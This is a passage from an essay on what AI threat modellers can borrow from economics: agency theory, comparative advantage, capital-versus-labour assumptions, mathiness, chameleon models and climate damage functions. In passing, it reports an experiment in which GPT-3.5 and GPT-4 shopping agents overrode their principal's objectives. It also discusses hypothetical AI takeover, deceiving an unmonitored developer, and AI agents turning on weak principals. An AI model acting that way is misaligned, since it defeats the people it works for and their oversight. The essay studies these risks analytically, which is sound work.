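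The ordinary situation has the advantage that researchers can run it many times. In a comment on Hanson's post, Phelps and Ranson describe a 2023 experiment in which they gave AI agents a simple online shopping task. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives. The GPT-3.5 agents responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what, while the GPT-4 agents kept more rigidly to their earlier training. Those models are now old, and a shopping task is very different from a takeover. But an author who used agency theory to predict such behaviour could test the prediction, as Friedman and Rodrik both require.

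### Growth and wages with advanced AI

Models of a whole economy raise the same problem on a larger scale. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates how much AI will raise productivity in ten years by multiplying the share of tasks it affects by the average saving on each. Drawing on other research, he supposes that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that using it will be worth the cost within ten years in just under a quarter of those. That leaves about 4.6% of tasks. With an average saving of roughly 15%, the gain is

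0.046 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7% over the whole ten years.

Readers can see which numbers to dispute. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the same multiplication would give 25%. But no choice of numbers can represent AI systems doing research that improves AI, because the calculation has no step for it. Acemoglu leaves out radical effects on science because he doesn't expect them to matter much within ten years. This is a negligibility assumption in Musgrave's sense, and he makes it only for those ten years, so his estimate is a poor guide to a world where AI can do every job.

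Economists have a better-known argument about that world, from the theory of international trade. They argue that people will still have paid work even if AI is better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. Suppose that in an hour an AI can write 100 reports or translate 1,000 pages, while a person can write 1 report or translate 20 pages. Translating 20 pages takes the AI a fiftieth of an hour, in which it could have written 2 reports. It takes the person an hour, in which they could have written only 1. Both therefore gain if the AI gives the person 1.5 reports for translating the 20 pages.

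Jan Kulveit replies that the AI may not have to give up anything, because its owner can start another copy. If a copy costs $1 an hour to run and translates 1,000 pages in that hour, nobody will pay a person more than 2 cents for 20 pages. The person still has a comparative advantage in translation but can't live on it. If arranging and checking the person's work costs more than 2 cents, nobody will hire them.

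Some economists answer that copies need computing power, which will remain scarce. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues that AI will therefore always have something more valuable to do than the work people could take over. This is a serious reply to Kulveit, but its conclusion depends on prices and no longer follows from a general theorem alone. For the translator to earn $10 an hour, an hour of the AI's time would have to be worth $500.

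*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which computing power can do all valuable work. In this model, wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job, and workers' share of total income falls towards zero as computing power grows. So economists can replace the assumption that Kulveit criticises, and the resulting model no longer supports the reassuring conclusion many people draw from comparative advantage.

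Rodrik has a similar complaint about how economists debate trade agreements. A simple model of comparative advantage shows that trade can benefit a country as a whole. To judge a particular agreement, an economist also has to ask who loses, whether anyone will compensate them, and how the agreement affects foreign policy.

### Four assumptions that AI may break

Kulveit's larger objection is that economists modelling a world with AGI usually change a few quantities and leave the structure alone. He admits that this mostly worked for earlier technologies, which enthusiasts also predicted would transform society, but he thinks it will fail for AGI, which could break some of economists' unstated assumptions.

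The distinction between capital and labour shows how much such an assumption can matter. Companies own capital, such as tractors, and can make more of it. Labour is work done by people, whom nobody can own or quickly multiply. An AI worker would learn and make decisions like a person, but a company could copy it like software. In a common textbook formula, output equals *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6, where *K* is capital and *L* is labour, and the wage is proportional to (*K*/*L*)^0.4. Wages rise by 32% if AI doubles the amount of capital, but fall by 24% if it doubles the amount of labour instead. The author's choice to count AI as capital or as labour therefore determines whether it raises or lowers wages in the model.

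Economists also need to be able to count agents. Carlier and Davidson note that competition between AI agents might keep their rents low, since it is easy to make more of them. But if 100 agents bidding for a job are all copies of one system, they may bid against one another like 100 contractors or cooperate like the departments of one company. An author who calls them "100 competitors" has assumed that they won't cooperate.

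Economists usually take property rights as given too. Kulveit points out that ownership often amounts to an entry in a database, which means something only while a state can and will enforce it. In Hudson's model, where nothing enforces property rights, the AI can kill the other traders and take their goods. An author who predicts that people will live on income from shares in AI companies is also predicting that some government will make those companies pay.

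Finally, economists usually judge outcomes by whether people get what they want, and treat those wants as fairly stable. Kulveit compares people after AGI to five-year-olds, whose parents can change their preferences by persuading them, pressuring them or just explaining the consequences. If AI can do this to adults, economists can no longer take their satisfaction as a sign that they are better off. Kulveit suggests that people might need strong legal protection from such influence, which would conflict with the starting assumptions of classical liberals. A reader replied that liberal societies already have some paternalistic rules, for example about addiction, and may only need more of them.

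Economics can address all of these assumptions. Kulveit himself mentions economists' work on families and on how preferences form. In his slides, Rodrik says that rationality and self-interest aren't essential to economic models, and that economists have built models without them. When someone asks about a factor that a model leaves out, he thinks economists should respond by modeling it. This is a good answer if someone then builds the model, but it doesn't support a forecast made before that model existed.

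### Economists' warnings about their own models

In *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015), Paul Romer uses the term "mathiness" to criticise economists who slip between the mathematical and everyday meanings of a word. One of his examples, in a passage that himaginary (2015) reproduces, is a model by McGrattan and Prescott with an input called "location". The word already had precise meanings in other economic theories, but none of them fits the equations. In the model, location has no unit of measurement and refers to nothing observable, yet McGrattan and Prescott assert that a country's supply of it is proportional to the country's population.

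Threat modellers can easily make the mistake of defining a word such as "power" or "capability" narrowly and then drawing conclusions about its ordinary meaning. An author might define an AI's power as its share of the world's computing hardware, prove that this share grows, and conclude that the AI will be able to overrule governments. Even a correct proof would show only that the AI's share of hardware grows. Authors should therefore declare the unit of each quantity and how someone could observe it, or state that nobody could.

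In *Chameleons* (2020), the finance scholar Paul Pfleiderer warns about models with doubtful assumptions whose conclusions people apply to the real world without enough criticism. Foss (2014), in *Chameleon Models and Their Dangers*, quotes a passage that explains how this happens. An economist shows that X follows from certain assumptions, and other people shorten this to "the economist shows that X". When a sceptic questions the assumptions, they reply that all models have unrealistic ones, and that everyone must take X seriously until the data reject it.

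That last reply uses Friedman's defence but leaves out the hard part, which is that economists must test a model's predictions. The people who give this reply accept the model because its predictions are still untested. In economics, someone may eventually test them, but a claim about human extinction could be shielded from criticism in this way indefinitely, and so could a claim that AI is safe. Since neither side can wait for the data, both have to let critics judge their assumptions by what people already know.

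Climate economics is perhaps the closest comparison, because it also deals with catastrophes that haven't happened. Cowen held up climate models as an example to people worried about AI. But in the abstract of *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck says we learn "very little" from *integrated assessment models*, which combine a model of the climate with one of the economy to estimate the harm from carbon emissions. He says that some inputs are arbitrary but have huge effects on the result. One is the discount rate, which determines how much future losses count today. A loss of $1 trillion in a century counts as about $370 billion now at a rate of 1% a year, but less than $8 billion at 5%.

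Pindyck mainly criticises the damage function, which specifies how much output a given rise in temperature destroys. According to a critique quoted by Conversable Economist (2013), modellers simply choose its values so that moderate warming causes a loss that seems reasonable, such as 1% or 2% of output for 2°C or 3°C. Any result for much higher temperatures is then an extrapolation without evidence. Suppose two modellers agree on a loss of 2% at 3°C, but one makes the loss proportional to the square of the temperature rise and the other to its fourth power. At 6°C, the first predicts a loss of 8% and the second a loss of 32%.

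Pindyck goes a little too far in saying that modellers have no data. According to an article from the Cato Institute, the creators of DICE, one of the best-known models, built its damage function by adding up estimates for particular industries and regions rather than estimating it directly from historical temperatures and output. Those estimates provide some evidence about moderate damage, but adding up separate losses can miss how they affect one another, and a catastrophe may consist mostly of such effects.

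Some modellers respond to this ignorance by giving each unknown number a range and running thousands of simulations. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy* (2017), Pindyck argues that this "would buy us nothing". In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robert Pindyck on climate change models* (2018), he explains that nobody knows the right ranges or even the right equations. He prefers a simple test of how the result changes with a few key numbers. The same advice suits threat modellers, because a thousand simulations that assume the square curve would never produce the fourth-power curve, and the neat spread of results might hide the more important uncertainty about which curve is right.

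### What threat modellers can still borrow

Economists' insistence on writing assumptions down carries over completely, because it doesn't depend on data. So does their practice of asking "what if" questions. Rodrik distinguishes the effect of a minimum wage on employment, other things being equal, from a forecast of employment. Likewise, a threat modeller can work out what an AI would gain from deceiving its developer if nobody monitored it, without predicting whether anybody will monitor it.

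Borrowing a result from economics takes more care than borrowing a method. Before quoting a result from agency theory or trade theory, an author should find the assumptions that produce it and check each one against the AI system. For example, much of the evidence behind the statement "economists find that agency rents are modest" consists of models in which the principal knows every option and a court enforces the contract, although the statement sounds like an observation about the world. The author may be able to keep the model and replace those assumptions, as Restrepo did with the assumption that labour is scarce.

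Rodrik's collection of models is useful even when the evidence doesn't show which model fits best. Threat modelers should look for something that the rival models predict differently about current AI systems. For example, if one model treats AI copies as competitors and another treats them as a single agent, researchers can have copies bid against one another and see whether the price falls. A falling price wouldn't prove that future systems will compete, but it would be more informative than another argument about whether economics applies.

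Authors can also look for repeated cases outside economics. Hanson advised Carlier and Davidson to compare strange future scenarios with similarly strange past ones, and they suggest looking at military security, where guards have killed the kings and national leaders they were supposed to protect. A ruler alone with an armed guard is a weak principal with a powerful agent. Agency theorists have mostly neglected this case, but history contains many examples. A researcher could find out whether rulers lived longer if they rotated their guards or had two units watch each other. However, human guards couldn't copy themselves and usually needed other people's support after the killing, so an author would have to argue separately that each lesson applies to AI.
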